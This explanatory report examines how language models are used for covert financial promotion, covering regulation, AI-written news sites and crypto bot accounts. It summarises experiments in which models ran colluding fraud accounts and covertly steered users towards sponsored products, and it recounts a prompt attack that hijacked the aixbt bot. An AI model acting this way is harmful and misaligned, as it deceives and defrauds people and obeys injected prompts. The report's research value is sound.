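# Language models and covert financial promotion

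## What a covert financial promotion is

A covert financial promotion is material that promotes an investment while hiding from the reader that somebody with an interest in the sale paid for it or wrote it. It usually looks like a news story, a piece of market analysis, or a post in which an ordinary person describes a good trade. Investment newsletters, mailshots and email spam carried such material before social media did. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let one person produce hundreds of promotional articles at little cost. A chatbot that answers questions about money can also steer users towards a product whose seller pays for the recommendation.

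The term "financial promotion" comes from UK law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the marketing of investments in Britain, and the *financial promotion* entry in its Handbook gives the core meaning as an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, communicated in the course of business. Investment activity includes buying or selling shares and, under the FCA's *PERG 8.7 Engage in investment activity*, taking on investment services such as portfolio management or advice. An appeal to do nothing doesn't count, so an article urging shareholders to hold their shares through a bad month is not a financial promotion in this sense, although it may help a large holder as much as an article urging people to buy. Other countries have their own terms, but this report uses "financial promotion" for those as well.

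Persuasion separates a promotion from information. A bare table of share prices is information. The FCA's *PERG 8.4 Invitation or inducement* also treats a table that compares savings products by interest rate and charges as information, even if the firms in the table pay its compiler for the customers it brings them. The table becomes a promotion once the compiler implies that the products in it are good buys. A promotion doesn't have to be paid for, since a columnist who takes no money can promote a share by telling readers to buy it.

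A promotion is covert when the reader cannot see the interest behind it. That interest may be a fee for the article, a commission on each new customer, or a holding that gains value if enough readers buy. Covert promotions are often native advertising, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes as content that resembles the news, features and reviews around it. Native advertising is not covert if a clear label at the top tells the reader what it is. Some sponsored articles are not advertisements at all. In one FTC example, a shoe company pays a fitness magazine for a feature on beautiful holiday spots, with no shoes in it, and the FTC does not count the feature itself as advertising. It does count an article called "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen" that a cabinet maker paid for and that mostly shows the cabinet maker's own products. Readers would take that article for the magazine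 writer's independent view.

On social media, the disguise is more often a person. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO, 2025) uses "finfluencer" for individuals who share investment content on social platforms, from general education to tips on particular stocks. Some are registered professionals, some are unregistered people working for financial firms, and some have no tie to any firm. Regulators disagree on how broadly to define the term. The Dutch regulator includes anyone who makes statements about investing on social media, however small their following, while FINRA, which oversees American brokers, means third parties whom a firm contracts or pays. The broader definition is more useful here because a finfluencer whom nobody pays may still own the shares they discuss.

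### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented case. A marketer holds 2,000,000 shares in a small lithium mining company, bought at 50p each, and commissions 400 articles in the style of "Five lithium stocks analysts are watching". None of the articles mentions the holding.

The marketer has no stake in four of the five companies in each list, and includes them to make the fifth look like the result of a survey. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns in its public alert *Beware of Stock Recommendations on Investment Research Websites* that an article may be part of an undisclosed paid promotion even if it comments on several stocks. The headline implies a recommendation, since most readers will assume that analysts watch a stock because it looks promising. Repetition also helps the promotion, because a reader who sees the same small miner on four websites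 in a week may well take that for four separate opinions.

Unlike the cabinet maker in the kitchen article, who hides a payment to the magazine, the marketer hides a shareholding, which would exist even if every website ran the articles for free. A "sponsored" label would disclose the payment but not the shareholding, which matters most.

### From the sponsor to the reader

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to perform language tasks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives generating, translating and summarising text as examples. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and supplies it to others, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do. The deployer is the person or business that uses the model to produce content or to run a service such as a chatbot. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*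 (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reserves "deployer" for those who build AI into products or services, and calls those who rely on a system without significantly modifying it "users". Under that definition, a marketer typing requests into an off-the-shelf chatbot would be a user. For promotions it makes more sense to call the marketer a deployer, because the marketer decides what the model should write and how the text is used.

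The chain starts with the sponsor, the person or firm that pays for the promotion or profits from the sale. In the lithium case, the sponsor is the marketer, who knows how large the holding is, what it cost and, presumably, at what price to sell it.

Whoever produces the articles comes next, either a hired writer or a deployer using a language model. Writers know that they are working to a brief and which company every piece must mention, but they may not know why. The model has even less information because it works from the text of the request, and a request for an article about five lithium miners looks the same whether or not the person making it owns two million shares in one of them. The model's developer is a step further removed and no better informed.

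The publisher runs the website or newsletter. A publisher that charged for the placement knows the article is paid content, but one that accepted it as a free contribution may know nothing about the promotion. The platform is the social network, search engine, app store or advertising system that brings readers to the article. It knows which accounts posted the links and who bought advertising for them. Apart from the people behind the scheme, only the platform has a fair chance of noticing that hundreds of similar articles on unrelated sites promote the same small mining company.

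The reader sees only the finished article. Everything listed above happened before it appeared, and the people involved have little reason to disclose it.

Real chains can be longer. ThinkAdvisor (2017), a news site for financial advisers, reported that SEC investigators had found public companies hiring promoters or communications firms, which then hired writers whose articles did not disclose the companies' payments. The SEC's *Fraudulent Stock Promotions*, another alert for investors, points out that even a promoter who openly admits to being paid may leave out that the money ultimately came from a company insider. The SEC has also accused writers of publishing several articles on one stock under different names, so that one paid author appeared to be several.

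Chains can also be short. A finfluencer who owns a share and praises it in a video is sponsor, writer and publisher at once. With a chatbot, a sponsor may pay the deployer to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. The chatbot then gives the recommendation in answer to a user's question, with no article or publisher in between.

### Why a hidden interest matters more for investments

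Disguised advertising leads people to buy many things. Someone who buys a bad kettle because of a paid review soon finds out it is bad, and loses only the price of the kettle. Investments are different for two reasons.

One is that the buyer has trouble judging quality at any stage. Economists use the term credence goods for purchases where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot tell even afterwards whether the purchase was right. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's whole cooler when a new gasket would have done. The car runs, and the owner never learns that the bill was too high. They count financial advice among such goods, because advisers usually know more than their clients about how well an asset fits the client, and may earn commission on what they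 sell. A share's price is public, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. A sound mining share can halve when lithium gets cheaper, and a bad one can double in a boom, so the price tells the buyer little about whether the article was honest.

How far a hidden payment bends advice depends on what the adviser stands to lose. Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, set this out in a small model. An adviser recommends one of two products, A or B, and earns a commission on whichever the client buys. If the client ends up with the wrong product, the adviser bears a cost, which may be legal liability, damage to reputation or a bad conscience. Let q be the adviser's estimate of the chance that A is the right one. Recommending A brings in the commission on A, less (1 − q) times the cost of a wrong sale. Recommending B brings in the commission on B, less q times that cost.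 The two come out equal at

q = 1/2 − (commission on A − commission on B) ÷ (2 × cost of a wrong sale),

and the adviser recommends A whenever q is above this point. With equal commissions the cut-off is one half, and the client hears about the product that more probably fits. Suppose A pays £20 more and a wrong sale costs the adviser £100. The cut-off falls to 0.4, so some clients hear that they should buy A although B would more probably suit them. If a wrong sale costs only £20, the cut-off is zero and everybody hears that they should buy A.

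Inderst and Ottaviani had in mind advice to one particular customer, not articles for a broad audience, though they allow that their model can be read more widely. Its result for the lithium articles is bleak, because the marketer's holding takes the place of the commission and a wrong sale does the writer almost no harm. An invented byline has no reputation to lose, and the writer will never meet the reader.

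In the model, suspicion partly protects the client. A wary client who knows that advisers earn commission expects bias and allows for it, even without seeing the figures, while a credulous client takes the recommendation at face value. Covert promotion makes wary people behave like credulous ones, because a reader who would discount an advertisement has no cue to discount a promotion that looks like a news story. Inderst and Ottaviani add that when an industry changes its practices quickly, consumers may not have had time to adjust their expectations. The arrival of cheap machine-written articles is plausibly such a change.

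The other reason is that the seller's gain may be the buyer's loss. The cabinet maker wants a sale, but the customer gets a kitchen, and the business benefits if the customer is satisfied. A sponsor who holds shares wants someone to buy them at a higher price. The SEC's alert on fraudulent promotions warns that people who buy through their own broker and never pay the promoter can still lose money, because their purchases may let the organisers sell stock that would otherwise be worthless. Whatever readers pay above the real value of the shares goes to the people who sold to them. The amounts for the lithium case are given later.

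This second argument is strongest for very small companies, which have little public information and whose shares trade so little that a modest wave of buying can move the price. A list article about a company as large as Apple would hardly move the price, so a misled reader would at least pay roughly what everyone else was paying. Some sponsors also do not need the buyer to lose money. A trading platform that pays finfluencers to bring in customers earns fees on their trades whether or not they make money, although this gives it a reason to encourage more trading than is good for them.

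### Undisclosed, misleading and fraudulent promotions

The word "scam" gets attached to all of this, and it blurs three situations that call for different remedies.

In a truthful but undisclosed promotion, every statement is correct but the promoter's financial interest is left out. The lithium miner exists and the article describes its licences and costs accurately, but the reader does not learn that the person behind the article owns two million shares. The FTC regards a misleadingly disguised advertisement as deceptive even when its claims about the product are true, reasoning that people give a text less weight once they know it is an advertisement.

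In a misleading promotion by a real business, the text itself leaves a false impression. The miner still exists, but the article presents a hoped-for opening date as settled, omits the risks, or cites "analysts" in the headline when no analyst follows the company. IOSCO calls the corresponding sales practice mis-selling, which covers deliberate or negligent misrepresentation of a product and misleading a customer about whether it is suitable. IOSCO notes that mis-selling can include deliberately leaving out key information. By that standard, a large enough secret holding might make an otherwise accurate article misleading, so the line between this case and the truthful one is not sharp.

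In outright fraud, the product is fake or a trap. For example, the mine being promoted does not exist, or the "broker" that takes the reader's money is a fake website. Regulators told IOSCO about finfluencers who collected large advance payments for products and services that often did not exist or were very poor. Pump-and-dump schemes are also outright fraud. Holders of an asset push up its price, often by spreading false information, and then sell.

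Suppose all 400 articles are accurate, readers buy the stock, the price rises and the marketer sells. The SEC calls this scalping when the person recommending a stock does it, and has alleged it alongside charges of fraud. A marketer can therefore commit something close to fraud even if every article is accurate, so sorting the articles by content isn't enough to determine what the marketer has done.

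Fraud with fictitious products is the best known of the three and in one way the easiest to catch, since someone can check whether a mine or a broker exists. The rest of this report is mainly about the other two. A careful reader may catch a misleading article by checking its claims and the impression they give against the company's own filings. But if an article is truthful and only fails to disclose that it is a promotion, the same reader can check every line about all five companies and find nothing wrong.

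## How language models produce promotions in volume

Before language models, the marketer with the lithium shares would have had to find people to write 400 articles. Writers can be hired for very little. *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026) reported that staff at Clickout Media, a British marketing company that fills websites with casino links, described pay as low as $1,200 a month for eight articles a day. At 21 working days a month, that is about $7 an article, so one writer would finish the 400 articles in 50 working days for about $2,900.

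A model does the same work for a few dollars. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and an 800-word article is a little over 1,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one article costs about a cent and all 400 cost about $4. If drafts and rewrites used ten times as many tokens, the total would be about $40.

The saving hardly matters to this marketer, who has £1 million in the shares and could easily have paid $2,900. It matters more to someone with £3,000 in a penny share, who would have spent most of that amount on writing. Cheap text probably has more effect by making small schemes worth trying than by enlarging big ones.

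### What else a model changes

A hired writer who has to deliver 400 articles will reuse a lot of text, and reused text is easy to trace because searching for one sentence turns up the other copies. A language model can write each article from scratch. For an experiment in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model write 11,900 scam posts, 100 for each of 119 kinds of fraud. They gave the model a profile of the intended reader for each post, so the posts differed in audience as well as wording. The next section covers how much such tailoring adds to persuasion.

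Language models can write in other languages with no extra work. In its first count of machine-written news sites, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news outlets, found 49 sites in seven languages, including Czech, Tagalog and Thai, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Some published hundreds of articles a day. The number of such sites has grown since. Prism Media launched more than 200 AI-generated local news titles in the United States on 26 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist* (2026). Prism suspended them about three months later, after a public radio station found that they distorted local reporting and ran it under fabricated bylines.

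Using a model instead of hired writers also leaves fewer people who could expose the promotion. Some hired writers later talk to reporters, and much of what Waugh learned about Clickout came from former employees who spoke anonymously. A marketer working alone with a chatbot has no employees who could do this, though the chatbot's developer may have a record of the requests and can close the account.

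A language model cannot supply readers. 404 Media, a technology news site, paid a freelancer $365.63 for an automated site that rewrote other outlets' journalism with ChatGPT. The automated site published dozens of articles in a week with no further work, but few people have reason to visit a site like that. Sites that Google already trusts are expensive, and a search specialist linked to Clickout spoke in 2023 of paying up to a few million dollars for one. Because writing costs almost nothing, most of the money in a large campaign goes to getting the articles seen.

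### Machine-written news sites

Clickout Media, which also trades as Finixio, is an operation of this kind. It buys websites with good reputations, adds pages that recommend online casinos, and takes a fee or a share of the gamblers' losses, up to 35% according to the same specialist. Google penalises this practice, known as parasite SEO (search engine optimisation), and Clickout tends to abandon a site after a penalty. Clickout's turnover was £40 million in the year to September 2024.

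Waugh's *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites* (2026) describes three sports sites, bought by Clickout, that were running articles by reporters with almost no trace online outside their own author pages. Identifai, a checking service, rated the reporters' portraits as AI-generated. One reporter gave the score of the Women's FA Cup final as 2-0 when it had been 4-0, and quoted a manager who had left the club the year before. A false football score mainly embarrasses the website, but a false drilling result in an article about the lithium miner would make an otherwise truthful, undisclosed promotion misleading, even if the marketer had never asked for a lie.

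Some articles carry real writers' names instead of invented ones. Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* that Ben Touati, a freelance writer who lost his job at Clickout in March 2026, found articles under his byline that he had not written. After Touati complained under data protection law, the company moved the articles to another name. In July, 28 German-language casino articles appeared under his byline on another of its sites.

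Clickout did not respond to Press Gazette, the trade paper that employs Waugh, before the March and June articles. In July it confirmed that it uses "AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits" and said it was working to make its AI agents more accurate. Press Gazette kept a screenshot of the match report that shows the errors. One former employee put the network at up to 300 sites, but its size is uncertain because the company rarely makes clear which sites it owns. Software ratings and empty online histories strongly suggest that the reporters do not exist, but this remains an inference.

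Most of this copy sells gambling rather than investments. The closest match here is Techopedia, a technology site that moved towards casino reviews and cryptocurrency investment content after Clickout took it over. Press Gazette's *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* reports that the company also bought several cryptocurrency news sites and turned them into AI-run sites about crypto and casinos. Aftermath, a games news site, found lists of gambling sites and crypto casinos on the titles it examined, but crypto casinos take bets in cryptocurrency and don't offer investments. The business would work just as well if a trading platform paid the commission, and the specialist spoke of turning sites into "casino sites and crypto sites". It is unknown how much of the crypto copy was paid for.

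### Finance writers nobody can trace

Another Press Gazette investigation concerns investments directly, but its link to language models is weak. Waugh (2026), in *Prolific finance journalists facing questions over identities*, investigated four writers who had published more than 1,000 articles between them in over 30 outlets, including Forbes and Investing.com. None of the four would prove that they existed, and none of the outlets could either. All four had written favourably about crypto projects linked to one public relations firm, MarketAcross. Two of them had promoted Gladius, a start-up that raised $12.7 million by selling a new digital coin and then collapsed, losing its investors' money.

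MarketAcross's managing partner, who also spoke for its sister company InboundJunction, replied that the business employs no journalists, that its staff do not operate the profiles, and that the activity seemed to date from years ago. He said two former employees, whom the company is suing, might be behind the allegations. Nobody has proved who wrote the articles. In September 2026 Press Gazette named four more writers it could not verify, and PPC Land reports that two outlets then removed those writers' articles.

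*Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) has AI in its headline, but the dates suggest that the four bylines did not depend on language models. The earliest article by any of the four appeared in 2015, one of them last published about six years ago, and the coverage of Gladius came years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only some of the profile pictures look machine-made. If the writers are invented, somebody kept them going for years by ordinary means and got them into outlets with far better reputations than Clickout's sports sites.

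That older trade could already produce articles in volume. InboundJunction said one client campaign, which included coverage by one of the untraceable writers, produced 117 articles. A language model makes it easy to produce 400. It also makes an invented author easier to sustain, since it can answer an editor's emails. Pressflow, a service that connects journalists with experts, rejected 25 of 37 applicants in one surge because it doubted they were authentic, according to Press Gazette's *Named*. Its co-founder had noticed little use of AI before the second quarter of 2025.

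### AI influencers

The Guardian reported on 21 June 2026 that brands were using AI-generated people in social media videos that looked like real customers' experiences, without disclosing that the customers did not exist. PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026) notes that no British rule required them to disclose this. The OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* records that the makers of the videos had signed non-disclosure agreements. These agreements will make it hard for outsiders to establish how common the practice is. The OECD's entry is a machine-generated summary of press coverage and does not independently confirm the story.

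The known examples promote consumer goods rather than investments. An investment equivalent would show an invented ordinary saver describing a good trade, and the video could be wholly fictional without making a false statement about the company. Viewers are poor at spotting invented people. When the consumer group Which? showed participants a set of real and fake videos, 70% failed to sort all of them correctly. The test was strict because a single mistake counted as failure, but people scrolling through a feed pay less attention than people taking a test.

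### Accounts that promoted crypto tokens

In crypto, model-run accounts have promoted investments under their own names. Andy Ayrey set up Truth Terminal, an account on X whose posts come from a language model. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. On 10 October somebody launched GOAT, a memecoin (a token with no business behind it), and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within days GOAT's total market value was $225 million, and it later reached $450 million.

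The model did not create GOAT, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, although part of the coin's appeal was the belief that a machine had thought of it by itself. Ayrey admitted that the system often relied on human discretion, and Blockworks, a crypto news outlet, reported that the model wrote the posts and he approved them before they went out. He also controlled the account's wallet and held 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth about $490,000, according to The Defiant's *Human-Like Typo by AI Millionaire Nukes Token*.

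A person who approves posts about a token they own is in much the same position as a finfluencer who promotes shares they own. Ayrey said that he had not traded any of his GOAT or put messages into the model's prompts, and no one has shown otherwise. He disclosed the size of his holding after a misspelled post had sent the price down. Many people had already bought the token by then.

Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes many crypto entrepreneurs and influencers trying to nudge the account towards their own coins. An account that takes in what people write to it can promote a product whose seller has paid nobody, and even the deployer may not know where the recommendation came from.

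The account aixbt posts market commentary and has its own token. In March 2025 an intruder got into its control dashboard and used malicious prompts to make it send away about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000, according to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025). An intruder with that access could presumably also make the account recommend something, and followers would have no way of telling that an intruder was behind it.

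Late buyers did badly. CoinMarketCap's *Latest aixbt (AIXBT) News Update* (2026) put the aixbt token at $0.0147 on 11 November 2026, about 98% below its January 2025 peak. Another token of this type, ai16z, was once worth $2.4 billion. In August 2026 its founder told investors to sell, and Webull's *An AI Agent Token Once Worth $2.4 Billion* reports that nearly all first-wave AI-agent tokens had fallen close to zero. Because the whole category fell so far, these losses are weak evidence of how much any single account's posts contributed.

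### A simulated fraud ring

In these cases, each account promoted alone. Ren and colleagues tested what happens when several model-run accounts work together. They simulated a social network of 110 users, all language models. Ten had instructions to cheat as many others as possible out of money. The other 100 each had an age, a gender and a personality, and behaved as ordinary users.

Each run began with fraudulent posts on the public feed. The fraudsters could then comment on one another's posts, message ordinary users privately to build trust, and ask for a payment. They could also talk to one another in secret. The researchers measured how many private conversations ended in a payment and what share of ordinary users lost money.

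| Model running the fraudsters | Private conversations ending in payment | Ordinary users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 2% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about equally persuasive in private, but DeepSeek-R1 reached more than twice as many victims because it was more active in public. Its fraudsters wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's, and the comments repeatedly returned their posts to the top of other users' feeds. Posting a lot was not enough by itself, since Qwen 2.5 72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 but defrauded only 2% of users.

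When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters from conferring privately, the share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%. This result is the most relevant to covert promotion, because accounts that back each other up look like independent opinions, as the four websites did to the reader of the lithium articles. Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, but none of the other models refused the work more than 0.3% of the time.

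The researchers also tested defences. Warning labels on the fraudulent posts and in private chats reduced the share of users who fell victim to DeepSeek-V3 from 15% to 10%, although a slightly larger share of its private conversations then ended in payment. A monitoring model that removed suspicious accounts reduced the share of victims to 3%.

The 41% figure is not a reliable forecast for people, because the victims were copies of one fairly weak model and the results depended heavily on which model played them. Against fraudsters played by DeepSeek-V3, 11% of users lost money when Qwen 2.5 32B played the victims, 4% when a larger Qwen model did, and 1% when DeepSeek-V3 did. How real savers would compare is unknown. The simulated users also had nothing at stake.

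The figures are also noisy. The paper gives 11%, 12%, 15% and 18% in different places for the same pairing of DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters with 100 Qwen users, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. One fraudster for every ten ordinary users is also a lot for a social network. When the researchers kept ten fraudsters but raised the number of ordinary users to 500, the share defrauded fell to 1.4%.

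The simulation also ended in a request for money under false pretences. That is outright fraud, and a promoter of real shares never has to do it. The simulation shows only that models available in 2025 would take on such work when told to and could divide it among themselves. The models on sale in late 2026 are considerably stronger. In the experiment, stronger models were generally better at fraud, though they were also harder to cheat when they played the victims.

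### How common these promotions are

In figures the FCA (2026) published on 26 November 2026, 33% of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Reports to Report Fraud, the national fraud reporting service, that mentioned suspected AI in an investment fraud rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, an increase of nearly 400%. Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* gives further details.

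The 33% figure is based on what respondents believed. Some will have mistaken a clumsy human advertisement for AI, and others will have missed well-written AI text. Only 49% thought they could tell whether a recording of a well-known person was genuine. Among under-35s, 56% believed they had seen an AI-generated investment promotion, but the survey doesn't show whether younger people see more of these promotions or are more likely to suspect AI.

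The survey has a worse problem with covert promotions. Someone who mistakes "Five lithium stocks analysts are watching" for journalism will truthfully answer that they have seen no promotion, so the survey misses more promotions the better they are disguised.

The 956 reports have the same gap and several others. A case is counted only if the victim discovers the fraud, decides to report it, and suspects AI enough to mention it. After two years of news coverage about deepfakes, more victims will mention AI even if the number of frauds stays the same. The starting figure of 193 was also small, so a few hundred extra reports produce a large percentage increase. A third of UK adults is roughly 18 million people, so the two measures have little in common. The FCA's average loss of £28,188 covers investment fraud in general, not only the cases that mention AI. Readers of a truthful article with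 a hidden sponsor would rarely file a report, because they wouldn't know about the sponsor.

The closest thing to a measurement of volume comes from gambling. In *Synthetic Seduction*, Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues (2026) studied 223 Facebook groups that promoted online gambling in a coordinated way, and reported that monthly posts rose from 2,121 before ChatGPT's release to 280,952 after it. They say that the timing does not prove the cause. They also found the groups by looking for accounts that posted in coordination between October 2023 and August 2024, so the sample would miss groups that had been active earlier and gone quiet. A simple script can also post the same link many times without a language model.

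The size of the jump is also doubtful. A search for everything the groups had posted since January 2017 returned over 70 million posts, but 280,952 posts a month over that period would total only about 26 million. The increase was probably large, but the 130-fold figure is unreliable.

No direct count exists of covert investment promotions written by language models. To count them, a researcher would have to know that a model wrote the text and that someone with a financial interest in the sale was behind it. Detection software helps somewhat in identifying text written by a model. Evidence of the financial interest is in contracts, bank transfers and brokerage accounts, which regulators, unlike researchers, can demand to see.

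## How far machine-written promotion changes what people choose

A sponsor gains from machine-written articles only if readers act on them. Experiments can measure whether they do, because researchers choose which product to promote and who sees the promotion. The fullest evidence on covert selling by language models comes from an experiment with books. Studies of investment decisions have used hypothetical money or very few people, and most other research on how well models persuade concerns political opinions.

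### Sponsored eBooks

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, to receive after the study. They ran two experiments and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Software secretly marked one in five of the books on display as sponsored, at random. The sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

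The search-placement group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The chat-placement group used a chatbot that showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the persuasion group, the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books. The labelled group got the same persuasion, along with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" tag on each promoted book. In the concealed group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice. The chatbots ran on five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b), which did not differ significantly from one another.

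| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

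Showing a sponsored book first had little effect on what people chose. In search, people chose sponsored books at a rate statistically no better than chance, and in chat the rate was only slightly higher. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the rate to 61.2%.

The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, whether or not people went on to choose them. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books, described them flatly, or linked the sponsored book to the user's own tastes. Plainly false claims were rare. The models chose their own tactics, so this analysis can't prove which ones caused people's choices. Similar tactics would suit the lithium articles, since a model could describe all five companies accurately but write dull paragraphs about four and an enthusiastic one about the fifth.

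The researchers measured detection by asking people afterwards whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. In the persuasion group, 22.3% reported some bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the average score of 17.9%. Most people therefore failed to detect the promotion because they suspected nothing. Shoppers whom nobody asks would probably notice less, because the question itself invited suspicion.

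Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower in the labelled group, but the difference could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the result is compatible with no effect and with a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled group also took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, in the second experiment. It is safer to conclude that the label left most of the persuasion in place than that it did nothing. The detection score of 35.1% seems low for people who had seen the tags, but it may understate what they knew, because anyone who saw the tag but did not regard an openly labelled recommendation as bias scored zero. The label didn't make the chatbots less pushy, and some presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

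Open persuasion raised sponsored choices about 41 points above chance, while concealed persuasion raised them about 21 points and roughly halved the detection score. The chatbots hid their intent mainly by promoting the sponsored books less aggressively. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 29 words longer than those of other books, compared with 67 words longer under open persuasion, and they wrote far fewer flat descriptions of the alternatives. The tactics they cut back were the ones most closely associated with sponsored choices. A sponsor therefore has to weigh sales against the consequences of discovery. An online shop that risks only some goodwill would probably prefer open persuasion, while a marketer who could face a fraud charge has good reason to accept about half the effect.

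Since the book was free, the researchers also tested how much people wanted it by offering them $1 to give it up. Depending on the group, 30.3% to 38.7% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of real conviction, because people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have taken the dollar more often. But the stakes were low. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred the dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. People who value both books at less than $2 may be easy to move from one to the other.

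The researchers then told people which books the chatbot had promoted and let them decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping a promoted book fell by about 5 points. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept one gave it up, and the rest kept it.

### Experiments with investment decisions

Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Turing Test*, studied written analyses rather than conversations. Five finance professionals and eight students with a background in finance each read a neutral summary of an earnings call, in which a company's managers discuss results with analysts, and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next three trading days. They then read an analysis arguing for one direction, written by either a professional analyst or GPT-4, and could change their predictions. The researchers removed the company names and paid more to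 participants who were right at least half the time.

GPT-4's analyses changed 31.3% of the students' decisions, while the analysts' reports changed 25.0%. Among the professionals, GPT-4's analyses changed 24.7% of decisions and the analysts' reports changed 28.3%. GPT-4's analyses changed only 15.6% of the decisions made by the three professionals with more than ten years' experience.

A sponsor with shares to sell needs positive analyses to persuade readers, but these were less persuasive than negative ones. When GPT-4 wrote as an analyst, its positive pieces changed 11.8% of the students' decisions, and its negative pieces changed 50.0%. When the researchers told it to write as a promoter, the share of decisions changed by positive pieces rose from 11.8% to 18.9% among students and from 13.6% to 31.8% among professionals. In both groups, accuracy fell from about 61% to about 45% after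 participants read an analysis, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

These rates are probably too high. To save money, the researchers used only 75 of their 234 cases, choosing those in which a forecasting program had changed its prediction after reading the analysis. The study had no control group that reconsidered its decisions without reading anything new, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. With 13 people, differences of a few points mean little.

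Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They had 3,309 people in Britain, the United States and India divide a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a safe fund and a risky one. Everyone then received one-sided information favouring one fund. A control group read short cards with points for that fund and against the other. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving money into the favoured fund. In one chat group, the researchers also instructed it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the other, they instructed it to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear.

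| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chat with covert goal | Chat with covert goal and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched most of the money to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved much further into a fund they already preferred | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked a small cash bonus on their plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to discuss the plan with an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

The percentages in the top row cover only people who had at first put most of their money in the other fund. Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.05 for the chat without manipulation, but the share of people who switched less than doubled, from 35% to 62%. A chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions not to lie was almost as effective as one instructed to manipulate. The instruction to manipulate had a statistically significant effect only on people who already preferred the promoted fund.

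The test measured whether people would invest a real bonus, up to £1 in Britain, in whatever plan they had chosen, so it also counted people who had resisted the chatbot and then invested the money. The outcome closest to a decision about people's own savings was whether they asked for an adviser, and the differences in those requests could be due to chance.

For *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues surveyed 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions in spring 2024. They asked each person to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, a task much like a decision these savers already face, and offered a bonus for good performance. Each person then saw an AI recommendation for either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio and could revise their own. The researchers put every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the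 aggressive one was 1. The two groups' final averages were 0.37 apart, compared with 1 if everyone had copied the recommendation and about 0 if everyone had ignored it.

If one recommendation put 40 percentage points more of the balance into risky funds than the other, savers who saw it would end up with roughly 15 points more in those funds. Of all the savers, 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested distance on average. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. Nobody was selling anything in this experiment, and people knew the advice came from an AI. It therefore shows how far savers follow a recommendation that looks disinterested, as covert promotion is meant to look.

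### Comparisons with human persuaders

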